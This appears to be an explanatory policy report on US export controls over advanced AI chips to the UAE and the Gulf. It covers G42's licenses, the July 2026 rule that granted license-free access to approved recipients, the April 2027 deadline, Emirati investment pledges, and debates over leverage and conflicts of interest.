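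Soliman argued that Commerce should publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what they had to build. Commerce could reasonably keep some details secret, such as how inspectors count chips, because they would help anyone trying to hide some, but this doesn't justify secrecy about the basic duties. BIS had published detailed conditions for approved operators in the Diffusion Rule ten months earlier. Without something similar here, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether G42 met its obligations or how strict they were.

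The investment pledges were a different kind of condition because they don't protect chips from diversion. Commerce did not mention them among the requirements in its November statement, but the Emirati side was more open about their connection to the license. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), his response to the license, lists Emirati investments in American data centers, energy systems and chip factories as part of the same partnership.

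### Why approval took six months

Officials in Washington disagreed about the deal from the start. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that national-security concerns were holding it up, chiefly the fear that chips would reach China. Just Security reports that the State Department hinted at continuing worries about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, possibly because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. It also reports that members of Congress repeated the intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE's relationship with China. G42 had tried to settle much the same concerns in 2023 and 2024 by replacing its Chinese equipment.

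US demands for Emirati investment caused a separate delay. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to finalize their investments before they got chips. This frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some senior officials, including David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had helped negotiate the agreement.

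Neither explanation is enough alone. If Commerce had been waiting only for investment, it would have had little reason to leave G42 out of the first licenses once the UAE had made concrete plans. If it had been worried only about China, those plans should not have affected the timing of sales to American companies. Commerce most likely issued the licenses that worried officials least because of the investment plans, then made G42 wait another month or two while the government decided how to supervise the company. This account relies on press reports citing unnamed officials, some of whom were on opposite sides of the dispute.

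Soliman also complained that Commerce had set no timetable for delivery after approval. Delays are expensive for the buyer because an AI chip loses much of its value once the next generation appears. Without a delivery date, a data center operator also struggles to plan for the chips to arrive when the building is ready.

### Promise and delivery

The table compares what each buyer wanted with what it is known to have received before the July 2026 rule.

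| Buyer | Chips sought | Licensed before July 2026 | Known to have arrived before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year (reported) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | A "first batch", number not public |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 a year (reported) | Microsoft: equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden and 60,400 under Trump. Others: totals not public | Microsoft: equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
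| Humain | 600,000 over three years | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Some Blackwell chips in December 2025, number not public |

The figures for what G42 and Humain sought and received come from Just Security, and Microsoft's come from Smith. G42's license covered about a third of what it had hoped to buy in a single year, and Humain's covered less than 6 percent of its three-year goal. The only number in the last column is for chips that Microsoft brought in under Biden-era licenses, so it does not show what the May 2025 agreement delivered. Microsoft may well have installed its GB300s by the summer of 2026, and other American companies may have done the same.

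G42 was not the only Emirati buyer. According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), Aleria was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips that August. Its plans included a US data center, so some of those chips may never have been meant for the UAE.

### Is the first phase of Stargate UAE running?

The first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus were not running in early December 2026. G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings that will provide this capacity, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and networks before customers can use them. Khazna was also preparing to start the next phase.

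TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase would be operating before the end of the year, which left a few weeks for commissioning. Even if Khazna misses that date, construction has kept fairly close to the schedule Al Otaiba gave in May 2025, despite Iranian attacks on the Gulf. The plan for the rest of the campus is less certain. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single site with several smaller, hardened ones.

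A finished building may not be full of chips. At two kilowatts each, the first phase's 200 megawatts would supply about 100,000 GB300s, which agrees with Chavez's figure. Just Security uses a more cautious ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts. On either figure, G42's November 2025 license would have left at least half of the first phase empty unless American companies brought in chips under their own licenses. The July 2026 rule removed the limit on G42.

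### What Saudi Arabia and Qatar were offered

Saudi Arabia started from nearly the same position as the UAE. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Nvidia announced a first shipment of 18,000 GB300s to Humain. Humain's November 2025 license covered almost twice that number.

It has since grown in steps of a similar size. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD chips were serving Humain's customers by about September 2026. In October Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). This would be enough for perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 chips. Humain has spoken of several hundred thousand, but its executives gave few specifics when asked about the plans on a Saudi podcast in May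 2026, according to Just Security.

On November 23, 2026, Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) notes that this is far more than the 35,000 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were each allowed in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because Commerce set the 2025 limits in GB300 equivalents, while Qatar's deal counts "advanced chips", and a chip sold in 2028 will probably be much more powerful than a GB300.

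As in the draft UAE quota, most of Qatar's chips are under American management, but QAI's share is a third, while G42's would have been a fifth. Qatar's quota is official, whereas the UAE's was only reported. It is also a ceiling, and BIS will monitor whether Qatar meets the security conditions. By then, G42 had no ceiling and did not have to wait for a license.

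## What did the July 2026 rule give the UAE?

The July 2026 rule let the UAE government, two Emirati companies (G42 and Core42) and eight American ones receive any quantity of AI chips in the UAE without a license. License-free access for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it. Every other buyer in the country still needs a license. BIS also eased its controls on many military, space and industrial goods.

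The rule removed barriers to sales of advanced AI chips only for recipients BIS has approved, but some early reports made the change sound much broader. AFP's *US eases export controls on UAE* (2026), for example, described it as "removing barriers to sales of advanced AI chips". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) warned exporters about such coverage four days after the rule took effect.

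### A better country group

BIS removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5. Exporters can now use license exceptions more often, but the change did not in itself permit any sale. Goods that needed a license because of what they are still need one unless an exception applies. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists seven exceptions that became available or broader. Under one of them, an American company's staff can bring equipment subject to missile technology controls into the UAE to use in their own work.

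Leaving D:4 also ended several restrictions on helping the UAE with rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometers or more. Squire Patton Boggs points out that Emirati government bodies now also appear to qualify for an exception covering cybersecurity items, including intrusion software and network surveillance tools. Governments in Group D can't use this exception, and BIS did not advertise that the rule appears to open it to the UAE.

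An Emirati company that BIS has not approved gains nothing from the new status when buying AI chips, but it may benefit when buying other goods. Squire Patton Boggs writes that such a company "gains nothing", which is too strong for those other goods. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that private buyers without approval may still benefit from some of the exceptions. It also notes that the State Department's separate controls on arms and many space items have not changed.

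BIS expects the new exceptions to save only about 50 license applications a year, but a single license can cover a large purchase. The one G42 received in November 2025 covered roughly $1 billion worth of chips.

### Why AI chips still need a license

Joining A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips. To keep that requirement for the UAE, BIS had to address two tiers of chips separately.

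BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement in the UAE for the strongest chips. The weaker data-center chips had no worldwide requirement, so BIS rewrote the relevant paragraph to name the UAE alongside the country groups.

In both tiers, a sale is exempt from the license requirement only if the "ultimate consignee", who finally receives the goods, and all "end users" are on a new list of approved recipients. Egan, Leiter and colleagues stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that it isn't enough for the purchaser to be on the list. The requirement also covers transfers inside the country, so G42 would need a license to resell a server to an Emirati company that isn't on the list, even if it received the server without one.

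### Who is on the list

The list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. The first three rows of the table show its three classes of recipients. STA, in the third column, stands for Strategic Trade Authorization, the most generous license exception.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Military, space and dual-use items under STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
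| Government agencies | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

The government class includes the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. It excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of government agencies. Excluding state-owned corporations is a significant limit because the state owns many of the UAE's largest companies. Abu Dhabi's national oil company, for example, can't rely on the government's approval to buy AI chips.

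BIS approved the American companies together with their subsidiaries, but its approval of G42 is narrower. The Federal Register text lists the parent company along with G42 Cloud Technology and Core42, but not Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centers. Khazna would therefore apparently need a license for any AI servers it received for its own use. American companies outside the eight, such as the AI developer Anthropic, need one too.

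STA lets an exporter send approved recipients certain military items, commercial satellites and spacecraft without applying for a license each time. It also covers some dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) for oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. The exporter must check that the recipient's approval covers STA, obtain written acknowledgements and keep records. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, STA does not cover drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Complete military aircraft, ground vehicles and ships qualify only if BIS has first been asked to make them eligible and has agreed.

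BIS says it included cloud companies in an exception that covers military goods because they need items such as thermal imaging cameras to secure their data centers. G42 and Core42 presumably need similar cameras, but BIS approved the two companies only for chips.

STA status can also make it easier to invest in the United States. Some foreign investors in companies with sensitive technology must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that an investor eligible for STA may be able to skip one kind of mandatory filing. Among Emirati investors, only the government itself seems to qualify.

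### What license-free access changes for G42

Listed recipients do not need STA for AI chips because BIS lifted the license requirement. Sellers therefore do not have to apply for a license, and officials have one less opportunity to intervene. Freifeld (2026) notes in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42's earlier licenses were contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the new arrangement would leave no room for that debate within the administration.

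The rule also changes how Washington can supervise G42. Because a license is no longer required, BIS can't attach conditions to one, as it did in November 2025, and the rule sets no replacement security duties for G42. G42 may still have such duties under unpublished agreements between the two governments. By February 2026, it had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

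The end-use controls still apply, so G42's approval would not cover chips that the seller knows will help train an AI model for Chinese military intelligence.

### Three buyers and one server

Suppose three buyers in Abu Dhabi each order the same Nvidia server for delivery in January 2027. The server contains eight H200 chips, so it falls under the strictest controls.

The first buyer is a ministry, and the seller needs no license. The seller only has to confirm that the ministry will both receive and use the server. If the ministry plans to hand the server to a state-owned company, the seller must apply for a license.

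G42 needs no license either and could order a thousand of these servers on the same terms. But if delivery were delayed until May, the seller would need a license unless BIS had renewed G42's approval.

The third buyer, a private Emirati cloud firm, is in the same position as before July. The seller must apply for a license, which BIS can refuse or approve with conditions. The firm could instead ask BIS to add it to the list, or rent the computing power from Core42. A customer who uses a server over a network never receives it, so the firm probably would not count as an end user if it rented.

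### How a company joins the list

A company in the UAE that wants to join the list must ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about how the regulations apply. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to tell the company. BIS must then start the process of adding the company to the list, so the wait could exceed 35 days even if everyone meets the deadlines.

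BIS says it will weigh American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's track record and ability to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig complains that BIS has not explained what an application should contain. The regulation BIS cites covers advisory opinions in general and does not mention this list. Cabinet officials have to consider each request, so a small cloud firm may find an ordinary license easier to get.

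BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. This gives MGX less than a place on the list would. Morgan Lewis notes that the statement appears in the rule's introduction, not in the regulations themselves. Each sale still needs a license, and BIS could deny one without amending the regulations.

### The April 2027 deadline

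G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days. Under the operative text, a note to the list, their authorization "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS adds in the introduction that the two companies will need to apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

The introduction implies that becoming an American company would be enough to keep the approval, but under the note the approval lapses unless BIS acts. G42 would therefore have reason to seek a notice from BIS even after a change of ownership. G42 can also apply to stay on the list as an Emirati company, so the deadline does not strictly require a sale.

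Squire Patton Boggs and Morgan Lewis both point out that BIS did not define "U.S. company". The term could mean a company incorporated in the United States, one headquartered there or one with mostly American owners. Morrison Foerster takes it to mean one headquartered there. The headquarters test that BIS uses for Chinese buyers also considers where the ultimate parent is headquartered. If BIS applied that test here, G42 could not qualify by registering a new company in Delaware while Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group in Abu Dhabi remained its parent. But BIS has not said it will use this test, and the vague wording leaves it free to use a less strict one.

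The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of that report, the options included an American majority shareholder and a new entity in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions. It had not announced a deal by early December, four months before the deadline.

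Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, but a majority sale would give an American owner formal control of a company whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother. As a compromise, a new American entity might own the chips while the rest of G42 stayed under Emirati control. This would work only if BIS accepted the entity as a U.S. company and approved it by name.

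TNW argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that needs no renewal. The eight American companies are listed without an expiry date, but BIS could remove any of them with another rule. American ownership would therefore give G42 a more durable permission, but not a guaranteed one.

If G42's approval lapses, the company will lose the right to new license-free deliveries, but nothing in the listing requires it to give up chips it already has. G42 therefore has a strong reason to take delivery of as many chips as possible before April, although the supply of chips and finished buildings will limit the number.

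### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its partners Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It also wrote that the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India shared at the time. According to Morgan Lewis, that status does not itself authorize any exports.

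The economic reasons were trade and investment. BIS described the UAE as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. BIS added in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own data centers with investment in American ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on the day of the announcement, citing the risk of diversion to China and Emirati investment in a Trump family business.

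Only some of the official reasons concern whether sensitive goods will stay in the UAE. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noted that the agency has its own export control officer in the country to work with local authorities. Greenberg Traurig, however, warns its clients of "significant risks" of export control and sanctions evasion there. The UAE is also the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the four international groups in which governments coordinate such controls. BIS's decision to approve chip buyers one by one suggests that it did not consider the UAE's own controls sufficient.

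The war probably affected the timing. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. But the war can't fully explain the chip access, since the two governments had agreed on large-scale AI cooperation in May 2025 and Washington had licensed chips for G42 that November.

So far, the UAE rule has not become the template for other Gulf states, although Morgan Lewis expected it to. Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, and Washington's November 2026 agreement with Qatar set a ceiling on the number of chips.

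## What does each side gain from the bargain?

The UAE has gained most of what it asked for: license-free chips for its government and its main AI company, and a place among close American partners in the export rules. The United States has gained Emirati capital for its AI companies, large aircraft orders and support in the war with Iran. But published figures account for only a small part of the $1.4 trillion the UAE has promised to invest, and neither government has announced a new Emirati concession on China in exchange for the July 2026 rule.

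The United States wants investment at home, sales for its chipmakers, energy and sites for data centers, political support, and fewer ties between the Gulf and China. The UAE wants chips, an industry that can outlast its oil, and American protection.

### How much of the $1.4 trillion is real?

The UAE announced the $1.4 trillion pledge as a ten-year framework in March 2025, two months before President Trump's visit. According to Semafor (2026), it covers procurement as well as investment, so an Emirati airline's orders for American aircraft count toward the target. PolitiFact questions whether the pledge is feasible, because it is several times the UAE's annual economic output. That objection is not decisive, since Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds can also draw on decades of oil savings.

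| Stage | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Investment in the United States and purchases from it |
| Commitments the White House counted in May 2025 | $200 billion | Deals with the United States |
| Deals announced by May 2026 | More than $100 billion | Investments, purchases and other deals |
| Spent | No itemized public total | Emirati officials speak of hundreds of billions |

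The White House figure comes from a breakdown that Fortune (2025) reported. The tally for the following year comes from *Delivering on Promises* (2026), a report by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a trade group that promotes business between the two countries. Its list includes three orders for Boeing aircraft, from Etihad, Emirates and flydubai, that total $65.5 billion. These orders are valuable to Boeing, but the airlines are growing and would probably have bought many of the planes anyway. The list also includes American spending in the UAE, such as Microsoft's plan to invest $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029.

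The Emirati investments with a published price are mostly smaller. They include a $4 billion aluminum smelter in Oklahoma and the $2.25 billion purchase of Traverse Midstream, which owns stakes in gas pipelines. MGX also joined the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company valued at about $40 billion, but the Council does not give MGX's share.

Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule. Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026) quotes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, as saying, "We are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago." In October 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes (2026) notes that he did not disclose the targets or show how the projects add up to that total. The pledge would require $140 billion a year if spread evenly. The Council's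 count could fall short of that even with the aircraft included, so probably either the first-year target was lower or the officials count more than the Council does.

The $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment that BIS cited in the July 2026 rule is hard to reconcile with official statistics. Direct investment means a lasting stake that gives the owner influence over a business, such as a factory or a large block of shares. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026) puts such investment from all countries at $5.86 trillion, so the UAE would have to account for more than a sixth of it. Yet the bureau's figure for the whole Middle East in 2023 was $50 billion, according to AGBI (2025), a Gulf business publication.

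Emirati investors may still own $1 trillion of American assets. AGBI reports that about 72 percent of Emirati sovereign funds' overseas investment is in portfolio holdings, which are ordinary shares and bonds. The largest fund alone has roughly half a trillion dollars in the United States. BIS therefore seems to have mislabeled a figure for total holdings. The difference matters because a fund can sell US Treasury bonds to buy part of a data center. As the law firm Steptoe points out, this changes the form of its American investment without bringing in an equal amount of new money.

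Earlier pledges suggest that the announced sums should be discounted. The BBC's *Did Trump really strike Gulf deals worth $2tn?* reports that Trump announced $450 billion in deals with Saudi Arabia during his first term, but actual trade and investment from 2017 to 2020 came to less than $300 billion. For all countries that made pledges in his second term, Steptoe could connect only $217.7 billion of new spending to named projects, about 2 percent of the $9.49 trillion the White House advertises, although many of the pledges have years left to run.

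### MGX's stakes in American AI companies

MGX has invested in three of the leading American AI developers. The table lists its main funding rounds in 2026, based on *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026), which carries a CNBC report, and *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round* (Combs, 2026).

| Company | Date | Raised from all investors | MGX's role |
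|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Participant |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Participant |
| Databricks | August 2026 | $5 billion | Co-leader |

MGX supplied only part of each sum. Its fund closed at $49 billion in July 2026, and some of that came from investors outside the UAE. PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund* reports that about 70 percent of MGX's capital goes to North America. At that rate, about $34 billion of the fund would go there, which is a lot of money for AI companies but less than 3 percent of the $1.4 trillion.

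The investments have also been profitable. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX gained $20 billion on Anthropic when the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq. This makes it less clear that the UAE is paying for chips with investment. American companies benefit from the capital either way, but a fund that expects to make billions might well have invested without getting chips in return.

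The timing supports that doubt. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that Gulf funding for American AI companies increased fivefold in 2024, when BIS still required licenses for the Gulf and was preparing the Diffusion Rule. It also reports that the Biden White House had arranged meetings in 2023 between Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Some investors may have hoped their money would improve their access to chips later, but the funding did not depend on having already secured that access.

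### Chip sales, sites and political support

Nvidia gains chip revenue, though less than the headlines suggest. G42's first license covered 35,000 GB300s worth about $1 billion. At that price, the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would bring in roughly $14 billion. But as long as chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell many of them to other buyers. Gulf buyers will matter more to its revenue if supply catches up with demand.

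American AI companies also need places to put the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) says permits and limited grid connections hold back new data centers in the United States, while the Gulf has capital, energy and accommodating regulations. Even before the war, the UAE was only modestly faster at connecting data centers. An analysis in Just Security estimates that it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center there, compared with two years in the United States.

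The UAE has also given Washington political support. It backed the American campaign against Iran and signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on supply chains for AI. It also decided to leave OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and plans to produce more oil. That should please the American president, who wants cheap fuel, but no public evidence connects the decision to chips.

Washington has moved one important Emirati company, G42, away from Chinese suppliers, but much of the Emirati state still uses them. G42 had replaced its Chinese hardware before the 2025 agreement. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* (2025) notes that the UAE's government services platform ran on a cloud from Tencent, a Chinese company. Phenomenal World adds that the UAE has continued to work with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

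### What the UAE gets

The UAE has already secured chips, its first aim, and G42's access lasts at least until April 2027. The country has made less progress toward a post-oil industry. Oracle plans to build its largest cluster outside the United States in the UAE, but hosting American companies' computers is different from having a domestic AI industry. Just Security finds that most new Gulf deals apply existing technology, such as the banking tools that G42 is developing with Spain's Santander. MGX's profits may replace oil income more reliably than a domestic AI industry would.

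The security benefits are less clear. Between March and May 2026, the United States approved arms sales to the UAE worth about $8.6 billion, including missile defenses and counter-drone systems. Iran was attacking the Gulf at the time, so the war explains these approvals better than the AI partnership does.

Some observers expected American data centers to give Washington another reason to defend the Gulf. The war is a poor test of that theory, because the United States was already fighting Iran when the attacks on the Gulf began. But the data centers did not deter Iran, whose first targets included sites in the UAE and Bahrain.

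### Who depends on whom?

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes the kind of power at work here. It argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub has power over everyone who needs it. That government can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of the article's examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system for payment messages between banks. American officials used its data to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

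Advanced chips are a hub in this sense because BIS can refuse a sale or make its approval conditional on reports about who owns and rents the chips. The July 2026 rule reduced both powers over G42.

American cloud companies give Washington another form of control. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that when an American company runs a Gulf data center, access to models and administrator privileges become "policy levers" that Washington can audit or revoke. This works better for the systems Microsoft operates in the UAE than for chips that G42 owns and runs itself, which will keep working if Washington stops selling more. The threat to G42 is then that its chips will become outdated as newer ones are released.

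AI companies also depend on Gulf investors, but less than G42 depends on Nvidia. AI companies worldwide raised $416.6 billion from January to the beginning of July 2026, according to figures in Ya Libnan. MGX's whole fund equals about 12 percent of that, and MGX will presumably spend it over several years. A company that lost Gulf investors could find others, perhaps at a lower valuation, while G42 could not easily replace Nvidia. Investors also can't take their money back after a funding round closes, so their influence depends on whether the company needs another round. OpenAI may need one. Phenomenal World cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has sought at least $50 billion from Gulf funds since early 2026.

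Hosting data centers could give the UAE more power than its money does. Once OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, its computers there will run on Emirati electricity and be subject to Emirati law. The UAE could threaten to interrupt service, although doing so would ruin its reputation as a host.

The UAE can use the relationship without threatening anyone, because American companies with Emirati shareholders or data centers have their own reasons to ask Washington to keep allowing chip exports. Just Security expects the July rule to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy.

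### Yearly licenses and lasting status

A one-year license and a permanent change of status can deliver the same chips this year, but they give the buyer different reasons to keep its promises. Suppose the UAE gains 5 units a year from the chips and gives up 2 units a year by keeping its promises on China. If Washington decides on the chips every year, the UAE gains 3 units a year by keeping its promises, or 30 over a decade. If it breaks them, it gains 5 once and then loses its supply. With permanent access, it gains 30 over the decade by keeping its promises and 50 by breaking them.

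This holds only if Washington would notice a broken promise and then refuse the license, and neither is certain. A refusal would reduce Nvidia's sales and anger the UAE, a military partner, so an official might overlook a minor breach.

The status in the July 2026 rule is not permanent either, because BIS can change it with another rule. But reversing it would be harder than refusing a license. Officials can block a license by simply not acting on the application. To reverse the status, they would have to single out an ally in public, probably over the objections of American companies that had built data centers there.

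The United States also has good reasons to offer lasting access. A data center costs billions of dollars, and a buyer that might lose its chip supply next year will build less or look for another supplier. If Washington wants large Gulf data centers full of American technology, yearly uncertainty works against that goal.

Lawfare proposed a middle course in 2025, under which Gulf states would keep their access only if they limited their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and replaced some Chinese cloud services. War on the Rocks suggested automatic "snapbacks", which would reduce a buyer's computing quota if barred suppliers or personnel gained access and restore it once the buyer fixed the problem. The July 2026 rule contains neither measure, though either would have let Washington keep some control without reopening the whole relationship each year.

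The UAE's investment pledge runs to about 2035, so it can slow its spending if Washington becomes less helpful. In the second year, by contrast, the United States handed over most of what it had to offer.

Washington keeps some leverage over G42 and Core42, because their license-free access ends in April 2027 unless Washington extends it. The deadline does not affect the UAE's place in Country Group A:5, the approval of its ministries or the listing of the eight American companies. Even if G42 lost its access, American companies could continue to install chips in the UAE.

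How long the leverage lasts depends on how BIS uses it. The rule favors American ownership, a concession G42 can make only once. If G42 received a listing with no expiry date in return for a sale, Washington would lose the leverage of the deadline but gain more direct oversight of G42 as an American company, which might be worth more. BIS could instead renew G42's approval for a limited period each time, restoring something close to a yearly license. Washington also keeps some leverage over MGX, which still needs licenses.

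### Did Washington ask for enough?

In their Just Security analysis, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the US administration, which treats diplomacy as a series of transactions, gave up control over computing power for remarkably little. They find that the July 2026 deal includes no new security commitments from the UAE and "no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia". They acknowledge one reported promise, that G42 will become mostly American-owned.

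The public record supports them, with some qualifications. The UAE had signed Pax Silica, and G42 had agreed to the monitoring system for its clusters, but both came before the rule and neither is a specific concession on China. The governments may also have agreed on unpublished terms. If so, outsiders can't check whether the UAE is keeping them, and a later administration may not feel bound by them.

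The administration presents the upgrade largely as recognition of what the UAE has already done. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, quotes a Commerce Department statement citing the UAE's "support in advancing U.S. national security interests", including in the war with Iran. Rewarding an ally can be sensible because it shows other governments that helping the United States brings benefits, but it gives Washington no leverage over what the ally does next.

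Officials also prefer rapid expansion to close control. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, makes a more detailed case. He describes the rivalry with China as a "compute marathon" in which the side with more computing power leads. He writes that the United States "must expand its aggregate compute capacity" and that partnerships abroad are a way to "outscale China". He also expects large Gulf data centers to stay "anchored to the American technology stack". But Soliman wrote six months before the July rule, in support of licensed sales. His argument is a good reason to sell chips to the Gulf, but it does not show that Washington had to give up licenses to do so.

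Emirati representatives say the new arrangement is safer. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the upgrade will strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The UAE's commercial attaché in Washington called the partnership "a new standard of what trusted partnership can look like" (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment*). Both speak for beneficiaries of the rule, and trust is a weaker safeguard than a license condition that BIS can enforce.

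### The Trump family's crypto firm

While the two governments were negotiating over chips, Emirati officials and funds were doing business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of the company for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, according to Phenomenal World. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and, according to Semafor, MGX.

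MGX also used USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues, to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The arrangement became public about two weeks before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The payment went to Binance, but World Liberty also benefited. The issuer of a dollar token normally takes in a dollar for each one, holds the money in safe assets and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

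Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July 2026 rule a "corrupt deal". Citing the president's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million in connection with the sale of the World Liberty stake. She and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the Emirati investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms. The White House's usual reply to questions about Trump's businesses is that his children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. That reply addresses the charge that he runs the company, but not Warren's charge that he profits from it.

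The payments and their timing are well documented, and they create an obvious conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that anyone provided chips in exchange for them. CNBC found nothing in the rule to suggest that the crypto dealings had influenced it, but such influence would be unlikely to appear in a regulation's text.

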